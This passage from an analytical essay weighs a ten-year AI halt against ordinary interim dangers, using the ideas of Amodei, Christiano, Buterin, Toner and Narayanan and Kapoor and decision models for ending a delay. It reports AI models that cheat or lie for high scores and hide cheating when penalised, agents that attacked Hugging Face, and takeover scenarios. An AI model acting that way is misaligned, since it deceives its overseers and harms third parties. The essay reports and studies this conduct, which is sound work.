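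His argument gives much less support to a ten-year halt. He writes that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to check that they do. This distinction between pacing and halting suits Anthropic, which earns its money from frontier models, although the limits he proposes would also apply to Anthropic.

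The danger Amodei discusses in a slowdown is that others might get ahead. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his view that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies. He therefore supports restrictions on advanced chips and stronger protection against model theft. In November, he added that AI is likely to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. This need for defense is a good reason not to stop while a rival continues, but a weaker reason to oppose a full pause, because the attackers' models would stop improving too.

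Christiano made a more urgent case in the Hinton Lectures, a series on AI safety, in Toronto on 9–11 November 2026. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. In the first lecture he said that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and even the president of the United States could not stop them. He said that no quantitative model or set of similar past events can supply a probability, so any number, including his own estimate of even odds for the fastest route, is a subjective opinion.

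Christiano expects trouble because companies train models to get high scores, and the models increasingly cheat or lie to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, a model sometimes learns to hide it better. He calls the available fixes promising but partial, and thinks developers on the present path may need to slow down or stop.

He thinks a slowdown has risks of its own. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports from the second lecture that he considers current systems already good at complex cyberattacks, and that he sees risks in not using AI while other people, companies and countries do. In the podcast interview that thezvi excerpts, he expects slowing down in the middle of a rapid rise to superintelligence to be painful and require sacrifices. Like his fear of theft, these worries apply mostly to slowing down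 late or alone, so they are weak objections to the early slowdown he prefers.

The remaining uncertainty is whether research would succeed given enough time. Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit working on a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, he puts the plan's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%. The stakes are high enough that even a small chance of success can justify a delay. Suppose the risk from superintelligence is 50%, and a ten-year halt brings a 10% chance of finding a method that removes it completely and that nobody would otherwise find in time. If the world survives the wait, the chance of a good outcome then rises from 50% to 55%. Even if nothing else improved in those ten years, the halt would be worthwhile as long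 as the combined risk from other dangers that superintelligence could remove stayed below about 0.9% a year.

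## The view that ordinary defences can keep the period safe

The calculations so far treat the danger of the interim period as something people wait out. Some writers think ordinary defences can reduce it in the meantime. Others think the danger is smaller than either side of the argument about delay supposes, or that it is an old danger to which AI adds little. The two positions are easy to confuse because they recommend many of the same defences, but only those who expect the defences to work have much reason to care how many extra years there are.

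### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposes in *d/acc* (2025) speeding up the technologies that make defence easier relative to attack. These cover physical security, biology, computer security and the information people rely on. The name d/acc stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. Decentralisation matters to him because he thinks that where attack is easy, people either live with a constant risk of catastrophe or accept a protector who stays in charge permanently.

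In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion. Adaptation can therefore lower the hazard rate even if AI itself stays the same. They recommend adaptation partly because controlling which systems exist becomes harder as more developers can build them.

AI safety researchers raised the objection Buterin found most compelling. They said his plan would be fine if there were half a century to spare, but AGI might be three years away and superintelligence another three, so somebody also had to slow the dangerous technology down. His milder proposal for doing this is legal liability for harm, which could extend to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks. If that were not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power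 by 90–99% for one or two years at a critical moment. For example, industrial AI chips could stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permit each week, with no way to exempt individual users.

Buterin therefore supports a short, purposeful delay. He writes that a year of "wartime mode" can easily be worth a hundred years of complacent work. That ratio is plainly a guess, but if it is even roughly right, what people do during a delay matters far more than how long it lasts. He opposes a general slowdown of technology because he thinks it would sacrifice enormous benefits and let whoever cheats get ahead.

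### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, accepts that AI could make it much easier for terrorists to attack a power grid or release a new pathogen, that some people would try, and that societies are not ready. But she thinks trying to keep such AI out of terrorists' hands indefinitely would be a mistake.

Toner's reason is that the cost of training the best model keeps rising while the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A terrorist needs only a fixed level of ability, and a task that needs a world-class computing cluster today can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. She compares this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until inspectors had to watch anyone who owned a large enough plot of land.

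She proposes using the "adaptation buffer", the period between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability, when defenders know what is coming but most attackers cannot yet use it. Developers can delay its end by keeping new models private for a while, and researchers can start it earlier by forecasting dangerous capabilities sooner, for example through trials of how much a model helps novices.

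Toner thought one such buffer had already begun, for models that help novices make known pathogens. She cited OpenAI's assessment of its Deep Research tool, released in February 2025, in which the company described its models as "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. If that ability becomes widely available about two years later, the buffer runs out around January 2027, when the imaginary coalition signs its ten-year halt. Buterin allows about five years for an ability to move from a supercomputer to a laptop, in which case the buffer would run out in 2030. On both estimates, the defences have to be ready well before the halt ends, unless the halt also stops people from making existing abilities cheaper to run.

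A halt would still help defenders, because no new buffers would open. Toner says she does not like humanity's chances if AI moves so fast that several new threats arrive together. Suppose a new dangerous capability appears every year, spreads widely two years later and takes four years to defend against. At any time, attackers then have two capabilities for which no defence is ready. If development stops, the last capability spreads in the second year of the halt and the defence against it is ready in the fourth. This example overstates the benefit of a halt, because models already in circulation can still become more dangerous.

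### Layers against a pandemic

Defenders can act at several stages of a biological attack. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and refuse suspicious ones. If someone releases a pathogen anyway, health agencies can look for it in sewage, governments can hand out masks from a stockpile, and building owners can filter and ventilate indoor air. Toner would add drugs that work against many viruses, a universal flu vaccine, and factories that can increase production quickly.

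Buterin imagines these measures in use in 2042. Pocket testers detect a new virus in the air. About 60% of people put on a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive. Filters have already removed much of the virus from indoor air, and the outbreak disappears within two months.

He needs both the filters and the behaviour, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. The filters halve that to 1.5, so the outbreak still grows. If 60% of people then take precautions that prevent three-quarters of the infections they would have passed on, the number falls to about 0.8 and the outbreak dies out. Without the filters, the same precautions leave it at about 1.65, so a government that paid for only one of the two would slow the outbreak without stopping it.

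Some layers cope better than others with a new pathogen. Screening works only if the software recognises the sequence as dangerous. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that most AI leaders privately fear a pathogen that spreads too quietly and quickly to stop, and describes one new enough to evade existing surveillance. Filters and masks don't depend on identifying the pathogen, but they protect only people. A commenter under Dickens's *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* thought the focus on human disease was too narrow, because an attacker could also release mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), and defenders would then have to protect whole ecosystems.

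The layers are at very different stages. In January 2025, Buterin saw progress on open-source vaccines and growing recognition that indoor air matters, but schools and offices would still need refitting. Toner calls her list a sketch by someone who is not an expert in biosecurity. Neither gives a budget or a completion date. They make a good case that layered defence would work if somebody built it, but they do not show that it will be ready by 2029 or 2030.

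### How defence changes the sums

In the earlier example, the risk from AI is 0.3% a year during a ten-year halt and then rises for four years until superintelligence arrives. Without the halt, there are only the four years of rising risk. Now suppose that in every year after the first, defensive work removes a further fifth of the risk that would otherwise remain.

| Defensive work | Interim risk without a halt | Interim risk with a ten-year halt |
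|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 5.8% |
| Defenders must start again when AI advances after the halt | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| Defences built during the halt keep working afterwards | 2.0% | 1.5% |

If the defences last, the halt makes the interim period safer even without counting the gain from alignment research, because defenders get ten relatively quiet years to prepare for four dangerous ones. If defenders have to start again, the halt adds 1.3 percentage points of risk, which alignment research would have to offset. Clean air should work about as well against a pathogen designed in 2038 as against one designed in 2028, while a list of dangerous sequences or a patch for a known software flaw soon needs replacing. A government planning to use a halt for defence should therefore put more of its money into measures that work without knowing the threat.

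### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that the period is so unusual. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed the world but remained tools that people could control. They expect AI's large effects to take decades.

They distinguish three stages, which are progress in AI methods, the building of products with those methods, and the adoption of those products, and find limits on speed at each. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. Driverless cars took more than two decades, because developers had to collect experience on real roads, where mistakes can do serious harm. Faster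 software also cannot remove the wait when new knowledge requires experiments on people, as in drug testing.

Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt sudden economic upheaval, but it does little to limit misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan accept in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. Their case on misuse relies on other bottlenecks, since someone attempting a biological attack still needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from text. They would put defences at those bottlenecks rather than in the model, because a marketer and a fraudster could ask it for the same persuasive email.

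For the same reason, they argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk. Information about bioweapons is already widely available online, and controls on dangerous materials work against attackers with or without AI. They are right about the controls, but AI could still increase the danger, and the world would then need more of the same defence. Suppose 1,000 people could carry out an attack, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in a given year. The risk is then 0.1% a year. If AI raises the number of capable people to 20,000, the risk rises to 2%, and screening that stops nine attacks in ten lowers it only to 0.2%, still twice the original figure.

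Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's benefits and risks come mainly from its use, so the speed of progress in methods does not directly affect either. If so, neither speeding up nor halting that progress would change the danger much. They would still oppose a halt enforced by limiting who may have powerful AI, because they think such limits concentrate the technology in a few companies, leave everyone exposed if a model leaks, and deny defenders good tools.

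Their indifference to the pace of progress also depends on their doubts about superintelligence, a concept they consider incoherent as usually presented. They class catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show this. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this, along with their claims about slow diffusion and speed limits. A reader could accept everything Narayanan and Kapoor say about electricity and factories and still want a delay, out of fear of what comes at the end of the interim period.

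### The Breakthrough Journal's critique

*p(Doom) Is Stupid* (Breakthrough Journal, 2026) is by two writers who have spent much of their careers arguing against predictions of environmental doom and claim no special knowledge of AI. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Their earlier work leads them to expect that new risks will resemble old ones more than people admit, and that the remedies will be more readily available and less sweeping.

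They write that governments, criminals and other groups can use AI to do terrible damage, even if the software is not autonomous. But they reject the idea of AI acting on its own motives. In their account of the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents had learned to cheat because training rewarded cheating that went undetected. They say OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing power in a poorly secured test environment, with its usual safeguards switched off. They compare such tests to flying a prototype aircraft to its limits. The comparison is less reassuring because the damage reached another company, Hugging Face.

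They also think the debate pays too much attention to extinction. They discuss a 2025 study in which RAND, an American research institute, concluded that nuclear war might kill billions but could not cause extinction, because there are too few usable warheads. RAND considered it plausible that AI could cause extinction by secretly producing potent greenhouse gases on a massive scale. The writers ask why an AI able to commandeer that much industry unnoticed could not make more warheads. They conclude that extinction is the wrong standard for judging AI safety, since a nuclear holocaust is unthinkable whether or not anyone survives it.

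That is a fair criticism of the study and a sensible view of what governments should try to prevent, but it gives no reason to expect the years of a halt to be safe. They dismiss the danger that a halt is meant to postpone, and the danger they take most seriously, human misuse, would continue throughout it. Someone persuaded by them therefore has less reason to want a halt, but nearly as much reason to worry about what could happen during one.

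### Who will pay for the defences

All these writers rely on defences that somebody has to fund. In the example above, if governments did not start work until five years into the halt, the risk over the ten years would be about 2.5% instead of 1.3%.

The record on building such defences is poor. The commenter who raised mirror life also wrote that COVID-19 should have led to major investment in air filtering and sewage monitoring, but mostly had not. He added that in the United States, governments cut public health budgets and people lost trust in the authorities. This is one person's view on a forum, but Kapoor and Narayanan, who favour resilience as a policy, also call the US government's record on it underwhelming. They blame decades of accumulating vetoes and procedure. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on measures that both camps support, such as transparency and auditing.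 This is hard to reconcile with Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, where he says of readiness for catastrophic risks, "We have work to do but we're on track."

Buterin points out that clean air and secure open-source software would be hard to fund even with better politicians. Both benefit everyone, so it is difficult to charge for them, and avoiding central control rules out many of the usual business models. He has helped design ways for communities to fund such projects, but one of them tended to become a popularity contest that funded visible applications and not the obscure software they depend on.

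There are some signs of willingness to strengthen defences. In June 2026, according to Axios, the heads of AI at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter warning of AI-derived bioweapons and asking for more safeguards. RAND describes managing large-scale AI risk as one of five races between nations, which gives a government a selfish reason to spend. But much of the present interest comes from alarm about fast-moving AI, and a successful halt might calm people enough that the money stops and the wartime effort Buterin describes gives way to years of complacency.

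### What the record and the forecasts can show

No AI-assisted attack has yet killed millions of people. This is some evidence for the sceptics' view, but it is weak, because the relevant capabilities are new and a few years without such an attack would be likely even if the annual risk were high. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, call the habit of inferring future risks only from past experience the Lucretius problem. They recommend working out catastrophic scenarios systematically before assigning probabilities, since analysts cannot estimate the likelihood of an event nobody has thought of.

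The sceptics have a stronger case when they criticise the other side's probability estimates. Like Christiano, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these estimates are personal judgements, because neither comparable past cases nor a tested model supports them. They make this argument in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that they republished in 2026.

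Recent forecasts support this. Axios reports a survey of 272 researchers by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project in which AI systems make the predictions, and *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (The Irish Times, 2026) gives two sets of older human estimates. The last column of the table below spreads each forecast evenly over its period.

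| Forecasters | Event | Probability | Roughly, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 272 researchers | AI-enabled weapons or mass harm: over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in damage | 12% by 2030 | 3% |
| AI forecasters | AI kills about a billion people | under 5% by 2050 | under 0.2% |
| 89 superforecasters and other experts | AI catastrophe kills at least 10% of humanity | 2.1% by 2100 | 0.03% |
| Nine expert forecasters | AI catastrophe kills most of humanity | 30.5% by 2200 | 0.2% |

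Much of the spread arises because the forecasts cover different events, and $100 billion of damage is a far lower threshold than a billion deaths. But the nine forecasters' annual probability for a catastrophe that kills most of humanity was about seven times the group of 89's for one that kills at least a tenth. Any catastrophe that kills most of humanity also kills at least a tenth, so the two groups must be at least that far apart on either definition. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that she suspects the lower figures are nearer the truth, but she takes the disagreement as a sign that forecasters are "clueless".

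If the forecasts are that poor, they cannot show that the interim is safe either. The 272 researchers put the chance of a weapons catastrophe above 20% without efforts to reduce the risk, so they evidently think defence already reduces it considerably, but that is also a judgement. Harford sees more promise in forecasting smaller harms, such as a thousand deaths or a loss of a billion pounds, because people can check those predictions and may learn something about larger harms from them.

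Narayanan and Kapoor would avoid having to estimate the yearly danger by choosing policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if their assumptions turn out to be wrong. Examples include screening DNA orders, cleaning indoor air and building early-warning systems. But a ten-year halt would do harm if the danger from superintelligence is small, so a government considering one still needs at least a rough estimate of the yearly danger.

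## How much annual danger justifies ending a delay

A coalition that has halted AI has to decide each year whether to keep waiting. Binder's 2021 model of this choice, which Bostrom calls minimalist, has only two inputs, the hazard rate and the chance that a superintelligence built on a given date would be aligned.

### Binder's rule

Binder assumes that people can build superintelligence whenever they choose, and that an aligned one would make humanity permanently safe while a misaligned one would destroy it. The only aim is to make the good outcome as likely as possible, so deaths from ageing and the everyday benefits of AI do not count.

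Let S(t) be the chance that the world survives t years of waiting, and p(t) the chance that a superintelligence built at that point is aligned. A good outcome needs both, so its probability is

S(t) × p(t)

Waiting lowers S and, if research goes well, raises p. With an annual hazard of h, S shrinks at the rate h. Write p′ for the rate at which p rises. The probability of a good outcome then changes at the rate

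S(t) × (p′ − h × p(t))

This is positive as long as p′/p, the proportional improvement in the chance of alignment, is greater than h, the annual hazard. The world should therefore wait until the two are equal, then launch.

Dividing by p matters when superintelligence is very risky. If p is 50% and the hazard is 1% a year, waiting a year removes 1% of that 50% chance, or half a percentage point. Research justifies the year if it raises p by only slightly more than that. Because p can't exceed 100%, waiting is always worthwhile if research raises p by more percentage points a year than the annual hazard. Carlsmith's threshold of 0.1 points a year follows this more cautious rule.

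To get a waiting time, suppose that the transition risk r, which is 1 − p, falls exponentially at a rate λ. Then p rises by λ × r per year, and waiting stops paying when λr/(1 − r) = h. Rearranged, that gives the transition risk at the best moment to launch:

r = h/(λ + h)

The starting risk does not appear in this formula. It affects how long people should wait, but not how much risk they should accept when the wait ends.

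If the transition risk starts at 20% and falls at 10% a year, nearly the same figures as in the earlier test of Carlsmith's argument, launching at once gives an 80% chance of a good outcome.

| Constant hazard | Launch when the transition risk reaches | Best wait | Chance of a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 1.0% | 30 years | 96% |
| 0.5% a year | 4.8% | 14 years | 89% |
| 1% a year | 9.1% | 8 years | 84% |
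| 2% a year | 16.7% | 2 years | 80.3% |

The recommended wait gains only 0.3 percentage points over launching immediately when the annual hazard is 2%, but 16 points when it is 0.1%. The wait is always finite, however dangerous superintelligence remains, because a constant hazard would eventually destroy the world and any gamble is better than that.

The same rule also gives the hazard at which a delay should end. The next table shows this hazard for three starting risks, again assuming research reduces the transition risk at 10% a year.

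| Transition risk when the halt begins | Hazard that justifies launching at once | Hazard that justifies launching after five years | Hazard that justifies launching after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% a year | 0.3% a year | 0.2% a year |
| 20% | 2.5% a year | 1.4% a year | 0.8% a year |
| 50% | 10% a year | 4.4% a year | 2.3% a year |

Someone who thinks superintelligence would have a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe can therefore accept a ten-year halt unless the years of waiting are extremely dangerous. Someone who puts that chance at 5% should object to the tenth year even if the annual risk during the halt is only 0.2%. Risk during the halt here means the risk of existential catastrophe, not of mass death.

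### A hazard that rises or falls

Suppose the hazard starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.2 percentage points each year, perhaps because dangerous models keep spreading. In the 20% example, the best wait is then about 6 years, when the hazard reaches about 1.3%. A coalition that measured 0.1% in the first year and expected the hazard to stay there would plan to wait 30 years. If it kept to that plan, its chance of a good outcome would be 39%, less than half its chance if it had launched on the first day.

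Now suppose the annual hazard starts at 1% but halves every five years as defences improve. At first, research improves the odds of alignment by 2.5% a year, which is well above the hazard. That benefit also shrinks, but it takes about seven years to halve, so it always exceeds the hazard and further waiting is always worthwhile. But the gains become very small. The chance of a good outcome rises from 80% to 91% over the first twenty years and never gets above 93%. If the hazard took ten years to halve instead of five, it would exceed the benefit of research after about 23 years.

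A world that starts at 0.1% annual risk may need to launch superintelligence within six years, while one that starts at ten times that risk can be right to keep waiting. The trend in annual risk therefore matters as much for how long to delay as for the total risk, and even a good estimate of today's annual risk would not be enough to determine how long to wait.

Uncertainty about the level is easier to handle. Suppose an analyst thinks a constant hazard of 0.1% and one of 2% are equally likely. The best wait would be 30 years at the lower rate and 2 years at the higher one. Without knowing which is right, she does best to wait about 8 years, close to the best wait for the average of the two rates. In this example, waiting too long is the worse mistake. Waiting 30 years under a 2% hazard is 26 percentage points worse than the best choice, while waiting 2 years under a 0.1% hazard is 13 points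 worse.

The rule can mislead if progress comes in jumps. Suppose the annual hazard is 1% and a research programme achieves nothing for five years, then cuts the transition risk from 20% to 10%. Until then, p′ is zero, so following the rule would mean launching at once. But waiting for the breakthrough gives a good outcome about 86% of the time, compared with 80% for launching at once. A theoretical project like Christiano's, which would either work or not, might produce such a jump, so a year without visible progress would be a weak reason to end the delay.

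### Danger that remains after success

Binder treats an aligned superintelligence as the end of all danger. If it only lowers the hazard, launching sooner gains less. Let h₁ be the hazard that remains after a successful launch, and count survival up to some fixed date T, such as the end of the century. The chance of a good outcome from launching at time t is then

e^(−ht) × p(t) × e^(−h₁(T − t))

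Each extra year of waiting then replaces a year at the lower hazard, h₁, with a year at the higher hazard, h, so it adds only the difference between them to the risk. The rule becomes p′/p = h − h₁. If superintelligence would reduce the hazard from 0.5% to 0.2%, the difference is 0.3%, and the best wait in the example grows from 14 years to 19. If superintelligence would not reduce the hazard at all, it would be best to wait until the fixed date, as long as research kept making any progress. Whether h₁ could be close to zero is a separate dispute.

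The calculation needs the fixed date because, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner show, long-term survival is possible only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero.

Unlike an annual danger, a danger that is equally likely whenever launch happens does not change the best launch date. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the arrival of superintelligence sets off a fatal war over who controls it. That multiplies the chance of a good outcome by 0.95 whether launch happens in 2028 or 2038. Trammell and Aschenbrenner reach a similar conclusion about risky experiments, where bringing the date forward leaves the total danger the same. But if diplomats could use the delay to make the war less likely, the danger would belong in the transition risk and add to the case for waiting.

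### Bostrom's phases

In Binder's example, research reduces the risk at a steady rate, but Bostrom expects a burst of progress once AGI exists. In one scenario, AGI is already available and its makers are choosing when to deploy it. Research reduces the remaining risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. A risk that starts at 20% falls to about 14% by the end of the first stage, about 10% a year later, and about 8% after another five years.

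For a 20% starting risk, Bostrom's best pause is 1.3 years, the length of the two fast stages. Just before the second stage ends, research is improving the odds of alignment by about 3.4% a year. The improvement drops to 0.6% a year in the 5% stage, so under Binder's rule the pause ends there, because Bostrom's background hazard is 2.5% a year. Any other hazard between 0.6% and 3.4% would lead to much the same pause.

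That 2.5% is an annual death rate, not an estimate of interim danger. Bostrom assumes the average person alive today has 40 years left to live, which works out to one death in 40 per year. Nearly all of these deaths are from age and illness, which a successful superintelligence might cure. On this measure, launching immediately is better than never launching unless the chance of annihilation is above about 97%.

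If Binder's rule is applied to the same stages of research, replacing ordinary mortality with a 0.5% annual risk of existential catastrophe extends the pause from 1.3 years to about 4.5, and a 0.1% risk extends it to about 33. (These figures leave out Bostrom's adjustments for impatience and for the declining value of extra years of life.) Bostrom's waiting times are therefore not evidence that the interim is too dangerous for a long delay.

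The advice to go "swift to harbor, slow to berth" comes from a version of Bostrom's model in which people can also choose when AGI arrives. In one case, AGI is five years away, the starting risk is 20%, and research removes 5% of the risk per year until AGI arrives. In the model, the best plan is to build AGI now instead of waiting five years, then pause for 1.3 years before deploying it. The same plan is best at a starting risk of 50%. At 80%, the best plan is to wait the five years and then pause for another 2.2 years.

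The case for hurrying to AGI also depends on the 2.5% figure. If the only downside of waiting were an existential hazard of 0.1% a year, Binder's rule would favour spending nearly three decades on research before AGI, because the 5% a year from that research is better than the 2% a year late in the pause. Researchers without access to AGI probably could not keep up 5% a year for that long, but at so low a hazard, even a much shorter period of useful research would be worthwhile.

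### Doubled mortality and safety tests

The table shows how Bostrom's best pause changes when he raises annual mortality from 1 in 40 to 1 in 20, in the scenario where AGI already exists.

| Risk when AGI arrives | Usual mortality | Doubled mortality |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.6 months | 2.9 months |
| 20% | 1.3 years | 6.6 months |
| 50% | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 80% | 6.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 95% | 6.3 years | 5.0 years |

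Bostrom calls the effect fairly modest, and adds that it would be more pronounced if the danger rose further. "Modest" fits some rows, but the pause shrinks by more than half at starting risks of 20% and 80%. At 50% it does not change, because research is still improving the odds faster than 5% a year when the second stage ends, and far more slowly afterwards. That row is stable because of the sharp boundaries between stages, which Bostrom chose for illustration. If research slowed gradually, greater danger would shorten the pause in every row that has one.

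Bostrom then drops the assumption that people know how risky their system is. Researchers instead run an imperfect safety test each time they have cut the risk by another fifth, and the developers launch once the results are good enough. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk at launch. He concludes that people should choose a policy for responding to evidence rather than fix a launch date. A ten-year halt with no provision for ending it early or extending it would give up the benefit of responding to test results.

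Critics have mostly attacked Bostrom's choice to count only existing people. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. A commenter on LessWrong objected that the same analysis would have told earlier generations to gamble everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied to critics that he would not argue for counting only existing people as the correct view, but thinks it may be part of a better one. His account of how research might speed up and slow down is useful for assessing interim danger whatever one thinks of that choice, but the usefulness of his waiting times depends on it.

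### Whether an early or a late pause gains more

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan tests the case for pausing late by modeling the 18 months in which AI might go from automating software engineering to beating top experts at virtually every cognitive task. In Gan's model, the value of a one-month pause is the share of future danger that a month's research removes, multiplied by the danger still ahead, minus the danger incurred during the pause.

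Gan takes the main inputs from the AI Futures Project's judgements, including a 75% chance of losing control of AI at full speed, which corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. At the start, a month's pause lowers this hazard by 0.117, because the month's research removes about 0.119 and exposure to the existing AI adds 0.002. The benefit of pausing shrinks as development continues. After about 16 months, a pause increases the hazard, because the AI of that time is dangerous to keep running and research can do little more to reduce the danger.

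This appears to contradict Bostrom's advice, so Gan looks for conditions under which a late pause would be better. A twelve-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power moved to safety research, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. Pausing at the start remains best even if stronger models make safety research three times as productive by the end. If half of what researchers learn early becomes useless for later models, the best time to start is about the second month, but waiting until then gains almost nothing. A much later pause is best only if both conditions hold. The best time to start is then after about nine months, which gives a 27% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

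Bostrom and Gan differ mainly over how much research improves once the dangerous system exists. Bostrom has the rate of research progress jump from 5% a year to 70%, while Gan has research productivity triple at most. If the jump is as large as Bostrom assumes, the case for pausing AI at its 2026 level is much weaker.

Gan counts only the danger of losing control of AI, so misuse would have to be added to the danger of pausing. Other dangers that superintelligence could end would need to add about 12% risk a month to cancel the value of pausing at the start, or about 2.4% a month if the full-speed risk were 25% instead of 75%. These thresholds are high because Gan assumes that research works extremely fast, which nobody has shown.

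Some safety gains also don't require a delay. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers moving computing power from customers to safety research while capabilities advance on their usual dates. In the main example, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. A coalition applying Binder's rule should therefore count only the safety that the extra time adds, not what more money or hardware could have achieved without the delay.

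### Jones's switch

Jones (2024) asks how long to run a dangerous AI. Houlden explains in *The AI Dilemma* that society can switch the AI on for a chosen length of time. While the AI runs, the economy grows unusually fast and each year carries a fixed risk of extinction. This fast growth stops when society switches the AI off. Bostrom notes that the best length of time depends heavily on how quickly people stop valuing extra income, and that people should accept far more total risk if the AI also lowers ordinary mortality.

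Jones's model has limited bearing on a delay because society in the model can switch the danger off, whereas a halt leaves existing AI models running. Jones's question would apply to a government considering whether to withdraw those models altogether.

### Why selfish actors accept more risk

Binder's rule uses the hazard to humanity as a whole, but a government or company may care mainly about its own survival. Its hazard is higher, because many events could destroy one country without ending civilisation. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1% annual hazard, and a government fears a 1% annual chance of a nuclear attack that superintelligence would prevent. If research reduces the transition risk at the usual rate of 10% a year, humanity should launch when that risk has fallen to 1%, but the government would launch at 9%, about 22 years sooner.

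A race greatly increases the transition risk a government would accept. If the government also sees a 10% chance each year that a rival will build superintelligence first, and counts that as total defeat, its effective annual hazard is 11%. It would then accept a transition risk of up to 52%. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the race to AGI, similarly argues that competitors systematically undervalue the option to wait because they see coming second as a threat to their existence. A binding agreement could remove much of that fear, but not the government's other reasons for haste.

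In Binder's model, publishing a safety technique could increase existential risk because a government's private interests differ from humanity's shared interests. Suppose the transition risk is 12%, too high even for the selfish government, and a new technique lowers it to 8%. The government now launches, though humanity would have done better to wait until the risk fell to 1%. Publishing the technique is harmful only if something would otherwise have stopped the government from launching. If the government would have launched anyway a few years later, when the risk reached 9%, the technique has made the launch slightly safer.

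A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* doubts that this is happening now. If developers will press ahead at full speed whatever the risk, safety work just makes the outcome better. The commenter thinks it could become a real problem if everyone were holding back, as they would be under a successful halt. It would then help if governments had similar estimates of the risk, since the one with the lowest estimate would be the most tempted to launch.

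### The inputs nobody has measured

Applying the rule requires knowing the transition risk, how fast research lowers it, the hazard and its trend, and the hazard that would remain after success. Nobody has measured any of these. Gan writes that no one has measured how much hazard a given amount of safety research removes. Gan treats Amodei's claim that current models make this research far more productive as a reason for optimism, but not as a number a regulator can rely on.

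Guesses about how quickly research reduces the risk differ widely. The next table applies each guess to the same 20% transition risk and assumes that research removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year. McAleese's guess amounts to halving the risk in 25 years, and Open Philanthropy's to halving it in 20. Gan's figure comes from fitting the model to the AI Futures Project's judgement of what a strict safety regime could achieve.

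| Basis for the rate of research | Share of remaining risk removed in a year | Hazard that justifies launching at once | Best wait at a 0.5% hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese | 2.7% | 0.7% a year | 10 years |
| Open Philanthropy | 3.4% | 0.9% a year | 13 years |
| The running example | 9.5% | 2.5% a year | 14 years |
| Gan | 64% | 26% a year | 4 years |

The annual hazard that would justify launching at once varies nearly fortyfold, so nobody can name a general level at which delay stops making sense. The waiting times vary much less because, as Bostrom noticed in his own simplest model, waits are longest when research is neither very fast nor very slow. Waiting is pointless if research is slow, and fast research completes most of the needed work within a few years. A halt of a few years therefore looks reasonable on all four guesses if the annual hazard is about 0.5%, but the case for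 a second decade is weak on all of them.

The 0.5% is only an assumption. At a steady 1%, the two slowest rates of research would not justify any delay, and at 0.1% all four would justify at least five years. Researchers can at least study some parts of the interim hazard, starting with how much existing models help someone who wants to make a pathogen.

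## Biological misuse over years of available AI

A large biological attack requires someone who wants to carry it out, can make a pathogen, goes unnoticed while making it, and ends up with one that spreads. Nobody is known to have started an epidemic this way. Righetti (2025) reports in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* that the most common explanation is that such an attack is technically difficult and that few people try, partly because of the difficulty. AI that made it easier could therefore greatly raise the yearly danger, but only to the extent that people want to use AI that way and nothing else stops them.

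### How the yearly hazard is built up

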